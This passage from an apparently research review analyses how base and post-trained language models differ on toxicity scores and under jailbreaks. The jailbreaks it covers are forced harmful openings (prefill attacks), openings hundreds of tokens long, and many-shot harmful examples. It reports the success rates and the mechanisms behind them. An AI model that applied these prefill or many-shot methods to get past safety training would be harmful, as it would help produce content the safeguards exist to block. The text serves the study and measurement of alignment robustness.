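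The same calculation for non-toxic prompts gives about 0.9% per completion for the base model and 0.1% for the post-trained model. The relative reduction is therefore 88% on non-toxic prompts and 76% on toxic ones, a much smaller gap than the 87% and 36% found with 25 completions. The odds ratio was larger on toxic prompts with 25 completions (47 against 10), but is smaller for a single completion (4.8 against 8.7). Per completion, post-training helps less in toxic contexts on two of the three scales, relative reduction and odds ratio.

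These per-completion figures are only an illustration, because real prompts don't all share one probability. If the probabilities vary between prompts, the true average per completion must be higher than the figures above. At the extreme, a model that always wrote toxic text after 62.79% of the prompts and never after the others would have the same at-least-once rate as the post-trained Llama, but 62.79% of its single completions would be toxic instead of 4%, a large difference for a user who asks for only one.

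### The same pair with one completion per prompt

Hawkins and colleagues tested the same two Llama models and found toxic completions for 14.0% and 7.2% of severely toxic prompts. That is a difference of 7 points, a relative reduction of 49% and an odds ratio of 2.1. The experiments differ in at least four ways:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hawkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Toxic set from DecodingTrust | RealToxicityPrompts with severe toxicity above 0.75 |
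| Classifier | Perspective API, for rude or disrespectful text in general | RoBERTa, for abuse of particular groups |
| Completions per prompt | Several, number not reported | One, from the most likely token at each step |
| Length of output | Not reported | At most 50 tokens |

The base model's 14.0% is close to the 16% in the illustration, but this is probably a coincidence. Perspective flags a lot of text that a hate-speech classifier doesn't, and the most likely completion isn't a random sample of the model's completions.

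The second experiment is a better test of whether post-training achieves a smaller relative reduction in toxic contexts. On the random sample of 1,000 prompts, this pair's rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%, a relative reduction of 52%, compared with 49% on the severe prompts. The odds ratio is 2.1 on both. In the other three pairs, the relative reduction was larger on the severe prompts than on the random ones. The comparison is imperfect because about a fifth of RealToxicityPrompts is toxic, and none of the eight models in these pairs wrote more than 28 toxic completions on the random sample. Still, the sharp contrast between 36% and 87% does not reappear with a single completion per prompt, which suggests that saturation produced much of it.

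Post-training may sometimes increase toxicity. In the same experiment, the rate rose in three of the 16 small subsets (four topics for each of four model pairs). The largest increase was for Llama-2-7B on gender, from 7 to 15 toxic completions in 100. By Fisher's exact test, if the two models had the same true rate, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.11. For the next largest increase, from 4 to 9 for Llama-3.1-8B on religion, it would be about 0.25.

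That test treats the two sets of prompts as unrelated, although both models completed the same ones. A paired test would use only the prompts on which the two models' results differed, but the published table gives only totals. The evidence for a real increase on gender would be strongest if the post-trained model produced toxic text on all 7 prompts that led the base model to do so, plus 8 more. The p-value would then be 0.008, but a standard correction for testing 16 subsets multiplies it by 16, to 0.125, so even this case is weak evidence of a reversal. The subsets also show little benefit from post-training for Llama-2-7B, whose toxic completions fell only from 46 to 44 over all 400 topic prompts.

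### Variety among completions

Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability depend on the most toxic completion in a batch. Both therefore fall if a model's completions become more alike, even if the completions are no less toxic on average.

Suppose two models each write completions that score 0.9 for toxicity one time in eight and 0.1 the rest of the time, so both average 0.2. The first model samples each completion independently. With batches of 25, its toxicity probability, the share of batches with at least one toxic completion, is 96%, and its expected maximum toxicity is 0.87. The second model always gives the same completion to the same prompt, so one prompt in eight gets 25 copies of a completion scoring 0.9 and the others get 25 copies of one scoring 0.1. Its toxicity probability is 12.5% and its expected maximum toxicity is 0.2. The batch metrics make the second model look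 much safer, although a user who asks for one completion runs the same risk with either.

Post-training could plausibly reduce variety in this way. Ideal RLHF reweights answers by their reward, which concentrates the output on fewer answers when some rewards are clearly higher than others. Waldis and colleagues also found stock phrases in post-trained models' completions, which suggests some loss of variety.

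Published scores allow a rough check of how much this matters. On the long prompts of Jain and colleagues, post-training reduced the average toxicity of Llama-2-7B by 66% and its expected maximum toxicity by 68%. Making the completions more alike would not by itself have lowered the average, so lower variety can explain very little of the gap for this pair. This check covers only the spread of toxicity scores, not the variety of wording.

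Swallow-7B shows the opposite pattern. Its average toxicity halved, but its toxicity probability, the batch metric, hardly fell. Most of the post-trained model's completions must have become much milder, while an occasional toxic one remained.

Taking a single completion per prompt, as Hawkins and colleagues did, removes the effect of variety on the score but does not capture the less likely completions that users will sometimes see. Jain and colleagues used one sampling setting throughout and caution that others could give different toxicity levels, because toxic text may be among a model's rarer outputs. Averaging toxicity over several sampled completions avoids both problems. Reporting that average next to a batch metric would show whether a gap comes from milder text, more uniform text or both.

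### Counting only what the prefix adds

Some studies of forced openings report how much a poisoned prefix increases compliance instead of how often the model complies. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, call this the Prefill Attack Rate and define it for a harmful request x and a prefix c as

P(comply | x, c) − P(comply | x).

One study tests whether training a model to respond alike to clean and altered prompts protects it against forced openings. Before that training, forced openings succeeded on 52.0% of 50 pairs of a harmful request and a prefix for the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, and on 36.0% for the post-trained Gemma-3-27B. The most successful method reduced the rate to 0.0% for both. The study calls the models "base" before this additional training, but they had already been post-trained, and it tests no models from before post-training.

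The subtraction makes sense for its original purpose, because it separates the effect of the prefix from requests that the model would have fulfilled anyway. It is misleading for comparing a base model with its post-trained version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model complies with 90% of harmful requests without a prefix and 95% with one, while the post-trained model goes from 2% to 54%. The increases are 5 and 52 percentage points. The base model could have risen by at most 10 points, so this metric makes it look far less sensitive to context, even though it complies more often in both conditions.

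Dividing the increment by the room each model had to rise gives the share of non-compliant answers that the prefix turns into compliant ones. With this correction, the two models look about equally sensitive, at 50% for the base model (5 of 10 points) and 53% for the post-trained one (52 of 98 points). The odds of compliance, however, roughly double for the base model and rise by a factor of more than 50 for the post-trained one. The increment, the corrected increment and the odds ratio are all calculated from the same four compliance rates, those of each model with and without the prefix, and a reader needs these rates to judge any of the three.

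An increment of zero is ambiguous for the same reason, since it fits both a model that always refuses and one that always complies. Gautam and colleagues added examples of refusals during training so that the model could not satisfy the objective by complying with everything. Their increments would be easier to interpret with the clean rates printed beside them. The main text gives Gemma-3-27B an attack success rate of 0.49 on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, while an appendix gives 0.49 as the share of those requests that it refuses. If either figure describes plain requests without a prefix, the model complies with about half of them, which leaves room for an increment of at most 51 points, but the reported increment is 52. The prompts or judging conditions may have differed, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

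In completion experiments, the increment is how much the rate rises from non-toxic to toxic prompts. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, it is 78 percentage points for the base Llama 3.1 8B and 60 for the post-trained version. By this measure, the post-trained model seems less sensitive to context, mainly because the base model started at 20% and had plenty of room to rise. The order reverses when the rates are compared as a ratio. The base model's rate is 5 times as high on toxic prompts as on non-toxic ones, while the post-trained model's is 24 times as high.

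### Errors in the classifier

All these scales depend on the labels being right for both models. A classifier that made the same errors on both would make the gap less clear without necessarily favouring either model. Errors that are more common in one model's output are a greater danger, and post-training changes the kind of text a model writes enough to make them likely.

Perspective API scores each text without the conversation around it. Hartmann and colleagues report that in Jigsaw's own early evaluations, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity. Later studies in their review found that the classifier also flags reclaimed slurs and African-American English too often, while it misses hate speech that relies on implication or background knowledge. False positives would make the gap look too small if a post-trained model answers an insult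 by defending the group it names, and missed hate speech would make the gap look too large if post-training replaces open abuse with politely worded prejudice.

Identity bias also complicates explanations of what triggers toxic text. Zhang and colleagues found that nouns, including words for minority groups, were prominent among the tokens that contributed most to very toxic outputs, and they treat such nouns as potent triggers. But they selected those outputs by a Perspective score of at least 0.8. If the classifier gives higher scores to texts that mention minorities, more of those texts would be selected even if they were no more toxic than others.

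The errors vary by language too. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the scores for several matched pairs are averages over German, English, Spanish and French. Both models in a pair were tested in the same languages, so the bias doesn't remove the gap, but it gives some languages more influence on the average than they should have.

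Another problem arises when the classifier used to measure toxicity also helped choose the training data. Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from pretraining corpora, and researchers also used its scores as training labels for methods that reduce toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a model that picks up Perspective's errors through such training will get good scores from Perspective. If Perspective was used to filter the post-training data but not the pretraining data, the gap would partly measure agreement with Perspective.

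### Replacing Perspective

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbered versions, so researchers could not go back to an earlier one. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, the toxicity ranking changed. A base model's score from an old paper therefore compares poorly with a new score for its post-trained version. Jain and colleagues advise researchers to re-run evaluations instead of copying earlier results.

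Researchers can follow that advice only until the end of 2026, when Perspective closes. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on existing text, but not to score a new model's completions.

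Llama Guard, one possible replacement for Perspective, had a correlation of 0.78 with it in the study by Jain and colleagues, so a linear relationship with one score accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other. The two classifiers agree fairly closely on which English texts are worse than others, but they could still give different gaps. If Llama Guard gave every post-trained completion a slightly lower score than Perspective did, the correlation across all texts would barely change while the gap would grow. Testing for such a difference would require scoring the base and post-trained completions in each pair with both classifiers.

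Other replacements also have problems. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model without changing its name. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier is reproducible and also comes with a clear account of what it validly measures. They recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise calibrated classifiers with published weights. When comparing base and post-trained models, a modest human-labelled sample from each would be especially valuable because it would show whether the classifier makes different errors on the two.

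### Refusals that repeat the insult, and text that answers nothing

A classifier that scores only the reply may give a refusal a high toxicity score because it quotes the words it rejects. For example, if the prompt is half a sentence that calls the neighbours "filthy parasites", the model might reply, "I won't finish a sentence that calls people filthy parasites." A closely related failure is known for counterspeech, text that argues against abuse, which Perspective sometimes labels as hateful. Base models rarely decline to finish a sentence, so this error mainly raises the post-trained model's score and makes the gap look too small.

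The high score is correct, however, for the first few words of the output from Zhang and colleagues that finishes an insult and then recovers. Scoring each sentence separately would show the recovery, but it would still mislabel a refusal that quotes the prompt. To label such a refusal correctly, a person or a judge model has to read the prompt and the reply together.

Base models cause the opposite problem, because they often produce text that neither fulfils a request nor refuses it. Asked how to break into a house, a base model might continue with five more questions, as if writing an FAQ. Gautam and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and it had to label each response "refused" or "complied". Those labels suit assistants, which usually do one or the other, but neither fits a list of questions. If the judge labels the list "refused", the base model counts as safe even though it only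 failed to answer.

The choice of metric can change the gap substantially. Suppose a base model fulfils 50 of 100 harmful requests, refuses 10 and goes off topic in 40, while its post-trained version fulfils 20 and refuses 80. Counting the off-topic responses as harmless gives a gap of 30 points. Excluding them raises the base model's compliance rate to 83% (50 of 60) and the gap to 63 points. The 30-point gap is the right one for comparing how often the models produce harmful text, while the 63-point gap better shows how post-training changes a model's response when it addresses the request, although the 60 requests may be easier than the other 40.

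Completion experiments can have a similar problem, because a short or garbled completion is less likely to contain anything offensive. Jain and colleagues suspected this of bloomz-560m, a small model whose completions averaged only 96 characters. A third category for text that answers nothing would deal with the problem in compliance studies, and a separate measure of coherence would help in both kinds of experiment. Gautam and colleagues measured their Llama model's coherence separately after finding that one of their training methods damaged it.

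## Harmful answers that have already begun: the effect of prefix length

Most post-trained models refuse direct requests for something harmful, while base models often comply. This difference shrinks quickly when the experimenter writes the start of the answer and lets the model continue. After 25 tokens of a harmful answer, several well-known assistants abandon it in fewer than one case in ten, and after 500 tokens some almost never do. Most studies have measured this decline only in post-trained models, so some conclusions about the difference from base models are inferences. The difference also shrinks more on some metrics than on others.

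### Refusals and their first words

The usual explanation for this decline is shallow alignment, which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) described in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their post-trained versions on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, with GPT-4 as the judge. With no forced opening, the harmful compliance rate was 68.6% for the Llama base model and 85.4% for the Gemma base model, compared with 0% and 2.1% for the post-trained versions.

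The post-trained models' refusals nearly always began in the same few ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the post-trained Gemma started with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The team then forced the base models to begin with words like these:

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
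| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The post-trained models' rate was 0% with each of these openings, so the longest one nearly removes the gap between the base and post-trained models. Qi and colleagues find this unsurprising, because people who write that they can't do something seldom go on to do it, and a base model learns that pattern in pretraining. Post-training could therefore make a model look safe merely by making a refusal its most likely opening.

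A rough calculation suggests how much of the gap such a shortcut could explain. Suppose that the Gemma base model began with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases, like its post-trained version, and otherwise behaved as before. Its harmful compliance rate would be about

0.967 × 3.9% + 0.033 × 85.4% = 6.6%.

The new opening alone would then account for 79 of the 83 points between the two Gemma models. For Llama, the same calculation with "I apologize" gives 16.5%, which accounts for 52 of 69 points. Neither calculation corrects for any refusals already included in the base models' unforced rates. The opening could explain most of the gap in both pairs, but post-training must also have changed what Llama writes after the first two words, even if it only made the refusals longer and firmer.

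### Divergence along a harmful answer

A refusal opening is enough to make a base model mostly safe, but post-training may have changed more than the opening. To find out where base and post-trained models differ, Qi and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same 330 requests with harmful answers and compared their predictions at each position in the answers. The post-trained models would not write such answers, so the team generated them with a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused.

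D(k) is the per-token divergence at position k of the answer, averaged over all the requests. D(1) compares the models' predictions before the answer has begun, and D(20) compares them after 19 harmful tokens. For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues conclude that post-training has little effect on the prediction of later harmful tokens.

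*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for a newer pair, Llama 3.1 8B and its post-trained version. On HEx-PHI requests, the divergence falls from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. In one analysis, the paper pairs the Llama 3.1 base model with the assistant from the earlier Llama 3 release. It may have done the same here, in which case some of the remaining 0.5 is a difference between releases. The team also seems to have measured the divergence while the model generated its own text, so the later tokens may not be part of a harmful answer.

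Even taken at face value, a difference of 0.5 is substantial, since cutting an insult's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 in a choice between two words gives only 0.37. Some later descriptions of shallow alignment are therefore too strong. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, write that a post-trained model departs from its base almost exclusively over the first few tokens, and that its distribution collapses to the base model's once an answer opens compliantly. In the figures from Bach and colleagues, the difference falls by about 70% but remains considerable.

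Much of the remaining difference between the two models may be stylistic. Bach and colleagues treat "base-favored tokens", those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the post-trained model does, as signs of unfinished safety training. But some base-favored tokens must exist wherever the two distributions differ, because the probabilities in each add up to one. The most common base-favored tokens were punctuation, formatting and ordinary words.

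A second experiment by the same team suggests that the remaining difference between the two models is more than style. At each step of generation, the team lowered the scores of the base-favored tokens in proportion to how much more the base model preferred them, which exaggerates the difference between the models. This reduced the success rate of four-token forced openings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than two points. If the remaining difference were only punctuation, exaggerating it should not have restored safe answers so reliably.

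The decline isn't inevitable either. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that after a model is trained to reason about safety, divergence stays high throughout its answers to safety prompts.

### What a small divergence can hide

Two models with nearly the same predictions at every token can still behave very differently over a long answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they differ only in how readily they abandon a harmful answer. At each token, the post-trained model turns back with probability 1% and the base model with probability 0.1%. The divergence at each token is

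0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.999) = 0.014,

which would be almost invisible on a graph that starts at 1.8. After 100 tokens, though, the post-trained model has turned back in 63% of cases and the base model in 10%. After 300 tokens, the figures are 95% and 26%.

The same applies to rare toxic words. If a base model gives an insult a probability of 2% at each token and post-training reduces that to zero, the divergence is only about 0.02. Yet over 100 tokens, the base model would write at least one insult 87% of the time.

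A large divergence can also be harmless. If the probability of starting a new line with a bullet point is 0.9 for the post-trained model and 0.4 for the base model, the divergence at that token is 0.55, which is higher than the late value Bach and colleagues report.

The values along a fixed text also don't add up to the divergence between the models' whole answers. That total does equal a sum of per-token divergences, but the sum has to follow answers that the post-trained model writes itself:

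The KL divergence over whole answers is the sum D(1) + D(2) + …, averaged over the post-trained model's own answers, with each D computed given the text so far.

Qi and colleagues used harmful answers from another model, which the post-trained models would almost never have written. To see how much this matters, suppose that each model decides with its first token whether to refuse or comply. The base model complies with probability 0.7 and the post-trained model with probability 0.01, so the divergence at the first token is 1.14. Over the next 100 tokens, let the average divergence be 0.1 per token in refusals and 0.5 in harmful answers. Adding up the values along a harmful answer gives 1.14 + 50, or about 51. The divergence between the models' whole answers is

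1.14 + 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 50 = 11.5.

Harmful answers add only 0.5 to this total, because the post-trained model so rarely writes one. A forced opening puts the model inside a harmful answer every time, so only its behaviour there matters, however little it adds to the total. Qi and colleagues write that post-training spends most of its divergence "budget" on the first few tokens. This metaphor is loose, because the penalty in RLHF applies to the model's own answers, which are rarely harmful, while their graph plots divergence on harmful answers written by someone else.

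### Compliance after a few forced tokens

Because divergence shows only where two models' predictions differ, Qi and colleagues also examined the text the models generate. They started the model's answer with the first k tokens of each harmful answer and let the model continue. As k grew, the post-trained models' harmful compliance rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

This rise is reported only for the post-trained models. The conclusion that the gap between base and post-trained models closes is inferred from that curve and from the base models' rates without a forced opening. The inference is reasonable about the direction of the change but doesn't establish its size. If the base models had stayed at 68.6% and 85.4%, a post-trained rate of 50% would still leave gaps of about 19 and 35 points. The forced tokens probably raise the base models' rates too, which would make the gaps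 larger.

Post-trained models can also begin a harmful answer without any forced text. When sampling settings make unlikely tokens more probable, a model will occasionally start with something other than a refusal. Qi and colleagues think this explains why models that normally refuse give harmful answers when sampled repeatedly at varied settings.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) come closer to a matched comparison in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*. They made a base and an instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B begin their answers to the first 50 AdvBench requests with openings of three lengths, up to seven tokens. Harmful compliance rose with the length of the opening in both models, and more so in the instruct version.

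This result is expected if the gap shrinks with prefix length, but the experiment's design weakens the evidence. The model labelled as base had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment compares an early stage of post-training with a later one. The team also drew several responses to each request and kept the one a reward model scored highest, which would tend to lower the rate of harmful responses from both models.

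The two models' harmful response rates also had very different room to rise. On the full set of 520 requests, with no forced opening and one response each, the fine-tuned base model gave harmful responses 65.96% of the time and the instruct model 0.77%. Choosing the best of 32 responses lowered the base model's rate to 43.65% and left the instruct model's at about 1%. From there, the instruct model's rate could rise by 99 points and the base model's by only 56. The instruct model's steeper rise therefore narrowed the gap between them, but doesn't by itself mean that the instruct model is more sensitive to the forced text.

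The result from Bach and colleagues is consistent with these findings. With an opening of only four tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 47.5%, close to the level that Qi and colleagues found for the older models.

### Openings of hundreds of tokens

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, extended the forced openings to 2,500 tokens. They took long harmful answers written by a deliberately misaligned model, cut them at different lengths, and searched the tested model's next 50 tokens for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". They tested post-trained models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss families, as well as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

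On AdvBench, forcing the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including the recent gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, the post-trained Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests, 1.3% of HEx-PHI requests and none from two other benchmarks.

The paper's graphs label the unmodified assistants "Base Model" to distinguish them from versions with added defences, but none of the curves belongs to a model from before post-training. The curves still limit how much more often a post-trained model could refuse than its base model. A base model can't refuse less than 0% of the time, so the difference can't exceed the post-trained model's own refusal rate. For Gemma-2-9B, the difference is at most 1.3 percentage points after 500 tokens. For the models whose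 refusal rates fell below 10% after 25 tokens, it is less than 10 points. A later paper, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), reports that each of its models refused at most 5 of 100 harmful requests after a strong forced opening, so the difference there is at most 5 points.

This limit applies only to refusals within the measured window. A model could abandon the answer later, or continue with something too vague to be harmful. If a model recovers in 1.3% of answers within 50 tokens, the probability of recovery is about 0.026% per token. At that constant rate, it would recover in 23% of answers within 1,000 tokens. A study that counts recoveries at any point would therefore find a larger gap than one that stops after 50 tokens. A late recovery would prevent much less harm, though, because the model would already have written a good deal of harmful text.

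Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also found that the amount of harmful text only partly explains why models continue a harmful answer. They inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of the answer. Most of the well-aligned models then refused in more than 95% of cases, even after long openings, although all the harmful text was still in the context. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate recovered to over 95% after a 500-token opening.

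The post-trained models could therefore still refuse in a context full of harmful text, but they mostly did so at the start of a turn. In these experiments, a longer prefix both gives the model more harmful text to read and puts it further from the last marker. Inserting a marker changes only the distance, and this restores most refusals. A base model has not learned to treat the marker as a place to refuse, so the gap between base and post-trained models could well reopen after an inserted marker, although the paper does not test this.

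### Current model families

The largest set of true pairs comes from Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), whose *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* finds that forced openings work against every major family of open models they tested. Their detailed results include base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. The table gives the harmful compliance rate on the 179 requests of ClearHarm for a selection of sizes:

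| Pair | No forced opening, base → post-trained | Forced opening, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.3% → 64.2% | 60.9% → 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5% → 67.0% | 88.3% → 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% → 36.3% | 89.4% → 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53.6% → 23.5% | 89.9% → 91.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.0% → 39.7% | 82.7% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.5% → 7.3% | 93.3% → 88.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 33.5% → 3.9% | 89.4% → 89.4% |

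A response counts as a success here only if two judge models both rated it as strongly helpful to the harmful request. Each model had five attempts per request and needed only one success. The forced-opening figures use whichever type of opening worked best on each model, so the two models in a pair may have continued different texts. Allowing five attempts and choosing the best opening both push the rates towards 100%, where differences are hard to see.

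Across the six Qwen3 sizes with a published base model, post-training lowers the rate of harmful answers by 22 to 50 percentage points without a forced opening, but by only 0 to 6 points with one. With 179 requests, chance could produce any one of these small differences. However, the post-trained model has the lower rate in five of the six pairs and ties in the other, so it may keep a slight advantage. The difference doesn't steadily grow or shrink with model size.

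In all seven Llama pairs that Struppek and colleagues tested, by contrast, the post-trained model complies more often than its base model when given a forced opening. The gap is 26 points at 1 billion parameters and 1 point at 405 billion. In the smaller pairs, the post-trained model also complies more often without a forced opening, the opposite of what Qi and colleagues found for Llama-2.

A likely reason is that the small base models write poor answers. Without a forced opening, the Llama 3.2 1B base model gave at least one harmful response to 97.8% of requests according to a judge that only classified responses as harmful or not. The rate was 17.9% according to a second judge, which scored how much a response would help someone cause harm. Post-training makes a model better at answering questions, and a forced opening makes it apply that skill to the harmful request. On the second judge's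 metric, the gap between base and post-trained models therefore reflects both how often they comply and how well they answer, and for small models the difference in answer quality can matter more.

The results also depend on which requests are used. On StrongREJECT, a second benchmark, the base and post-trained Llama 3.1 8B models scored almost the same, both without a forced opening (48.9% and 47.0%) and with one (84.3% and 83.1%).

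The baseline rate of harmful responses, without a forced opening, is uncertain. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Yuan and colleagues found harmful responses to 0.77% of requests, while Struppek and colleagues found them for 64.2%. Struppek and colleagues allowed five attempts per request, which explains some of the difference. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, their rate for a single attempt would be about 19%, still 24 times as high as 0.77%. Differences in requests, judges and sampling settings must account for the rest.

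For models that reason before they answer, the result also depends on where the forced text is placed. The Qwen3 figures in the table are for text forced at the start of the answer. When the text was forced at the start of the reasoning instead, the post-trained 14B model's rate was 55.3%, 34 points below its base model's, even though its rate was above 90% under each judge alone. Many of these outputs contain harmful reasoning followed by a refusal, which the two judges may have scored differently. There is little or no gap if the reasoning counts as output, but a large gap remains if both judges have to agree.

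OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was also much more resistant to forced text in its reasoning (17.3%) than in its answer (90.5%). The study includes no base model for gpt-oss-120b or Llama 4, so its results can't show what post-training contributed in these families.

### Where the gap closes

No experiment has found the prefix length at which a base model and its post-trained version become equally likely to comply. Struppek and colleagues compare answers that start from a prefix with answers that don't, but they don't test each pair of models at increasing prefix lengths. Yuan and colleagues vary the length, but only for one small pair whose base model is already fine-tuned. The other curves of compliance against prefix length don't include a base model.

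Several assistants lose most of their advantage in refusals within 25 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 takes somewhat longer, and the training behind that difference isn't public. In harmful content, the base and post-trained models in each current Qwen3 pair end up within 6 points of each other, while the post-trained Llama models go from better than their base models to slightly or clearly worse. Size makes a visible difference in the Llama family, mainly because the smallest base models give such poor answers, but no consistent difference in Qwen3. The predictions of base and post-trained models probably never become identical, since Bach and colleagues still found a divergence of 0.5 at later positions.

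A crossing point would also depend on what the prefix says. The first 25 tokens of one harmful answer may contain only a polite introduction, while those of another already give the first instruction. Token counts don't capture this difference, though the second prefix gives much stronger grounds for stopping. Olmo 3 would be a good family for measuring this because its developers have published the base model and the model from each later training stage. An experimenter could give all these models the same harmful answers, cut at the same points, and have judges score only the newly written text for harm and coherence.

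## Repeated harmful examples: does post-training change the starting point or the rate?

When a prompt contains earlier examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the model can still refuse from its first word, which it can't do when the opening of its response is forced. Post-trained models usually refuse after a few such examples, but many comply after dozens or hundreds.

Post-training could delay this change by making the model less likely to comply at the start, by weakening the effect of each example, or both. If it only lowers the starting point, enough examples will close the gap between a base model and its post-trained version. If it also weakens the effect of each example, the gap will last longer and may never close. The evidence for a lower starting point is fairly good, but few experiments have measured the rate at which examples increase compliance in both a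 base model and its post-trained version, and their results are mixed.

### Examples as evidence

A language model given several English words, each followed by its French translation, will usually translate the next English word too, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it also happens with harmful patterns.

The Bayesian account treats each example as evidence about where the text comes from. Suppose that a conversation could come from a harmful source, in which the assistant answers everything, or from a harmless source, in which it refuses harmful requests. Each example multiplies the odds of the harmful source against the harmless one by a likelihood ratio r:

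odds after n examples = starting odds × rⁿ,

r = P(example | harmful source) / P(example | harmless source).

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of this formula, in which each example adds log r to the log-odds. The log-odds plotted against the number of examples therefore form a straight line with slope log r, and the starting odds determine where it begins.

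The account requires only that the network's predictions change as if it contained two labelled sources. A much simpler task provides some support for this. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that language models often start with biased expectations about a coin but broadly follow Bayes' rule as they see more flips.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each harmful example doubles the odds. A base model that starts at 50% passes 99% after 7 examples, and a post-trained model that starts at 0.1% does so after 17. The table also shows what happens if post-training changes r:

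| Harmful examples | Base, r = 2 | Post-trained, r = 2 | Post-trained, r = 1.5 | Post-trained, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 50.6% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 20.4% | 2.5% | 98.5% |
| 17 | over 99.9% | 99.2% | 49.7% | over 99.9% |
| 29 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

With r = 2 for both models, the gap grows from 50 percentage points to 94 after 5 examples, because the base model's probability rises first. The gap is still 79 points after 8 examples and is nearly gone by 17. The post-trained model's odds are always about a thousandth of the base model's, and ten doublings multiply the odds by about a thousand, so its curve is the base model's shifted ten examples to the right. An experiment that stopped at 5 examples would suggest that post-training protects very well against this kind of context.

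If post-training also lowers r to 1.5, the gap is still about 50 points after 17 examples, and the post-trained model needs 29 to pass 99%. At r = 1, the examples have no effect, so the gap never closes. Post-training could also raise r, perhaps because training a model to refuse makes a compliant answer less likely under the harmless source. With r = 4, the post-trained model starts at 0.1% but reaches 98.5% after 8 examples.

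These are probabilities of the harmful source, not of a harmful answer. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues connect the two with

P(harm) = p_s + (p_h − p_s) × P(harmful source),

where p_h and p_s are the rates of harmful answers under the harmful and harmless sources. If post-training lowers p_h from 95% to 60%, say, a gap of 35 points remains even when the examples have made both models certain of the harmful source.

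### Suppressing a behaviour and restoring it

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the account first on small networks, where they controlled the sources. They pretrained models with GPT-2's architecture on artificial documents from five random processes, in equal amounts. They then trained the models further to favour one process and suppress the other four, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on documents from the favoured process alone or DPO, with the favoured process as the preferred answer and the others as rejected ones. They gave the resulting models a series of short sequences from a single process and measured how the probability of the correct next symbol rose with the number of sequences.

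They fitted these curves with a version of the Bayesian formula that has three kinds of parameter. The prior is the model's starting probability for each source. P₊ is the probability that the right source gives to the correct response, and P₋ is the probability that the wrong source gives to it. The third, K, measures how much the model learns from one example. The likelihood ratio per example is then

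r = (P₊ / P₋)^K.

A small amount of SFT changed the priors strongly but had little effect on the probabilities within each process, so examples could restore the suppressed behaviour. The prior shifted abruptly after a certain amount of training, which was greater for larger models. Heavier SFT also lowered P₊ for the suppressed processes. DPO changed P₊ for all five processes and lowered it for the favoured one, a known side effect of training on the difference between two answers.

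Light post-training changes only the starting point, at least in these models, but heavier post-training also changes the rate. The formula also fits the models less well after more training, so the fitted parameters are least reliable where the suppression is strongest. For an eight-layer model, the typical error rose from about 3% of the average probability after the lightest SFT to 11% after the heaviest.

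### A real model pair

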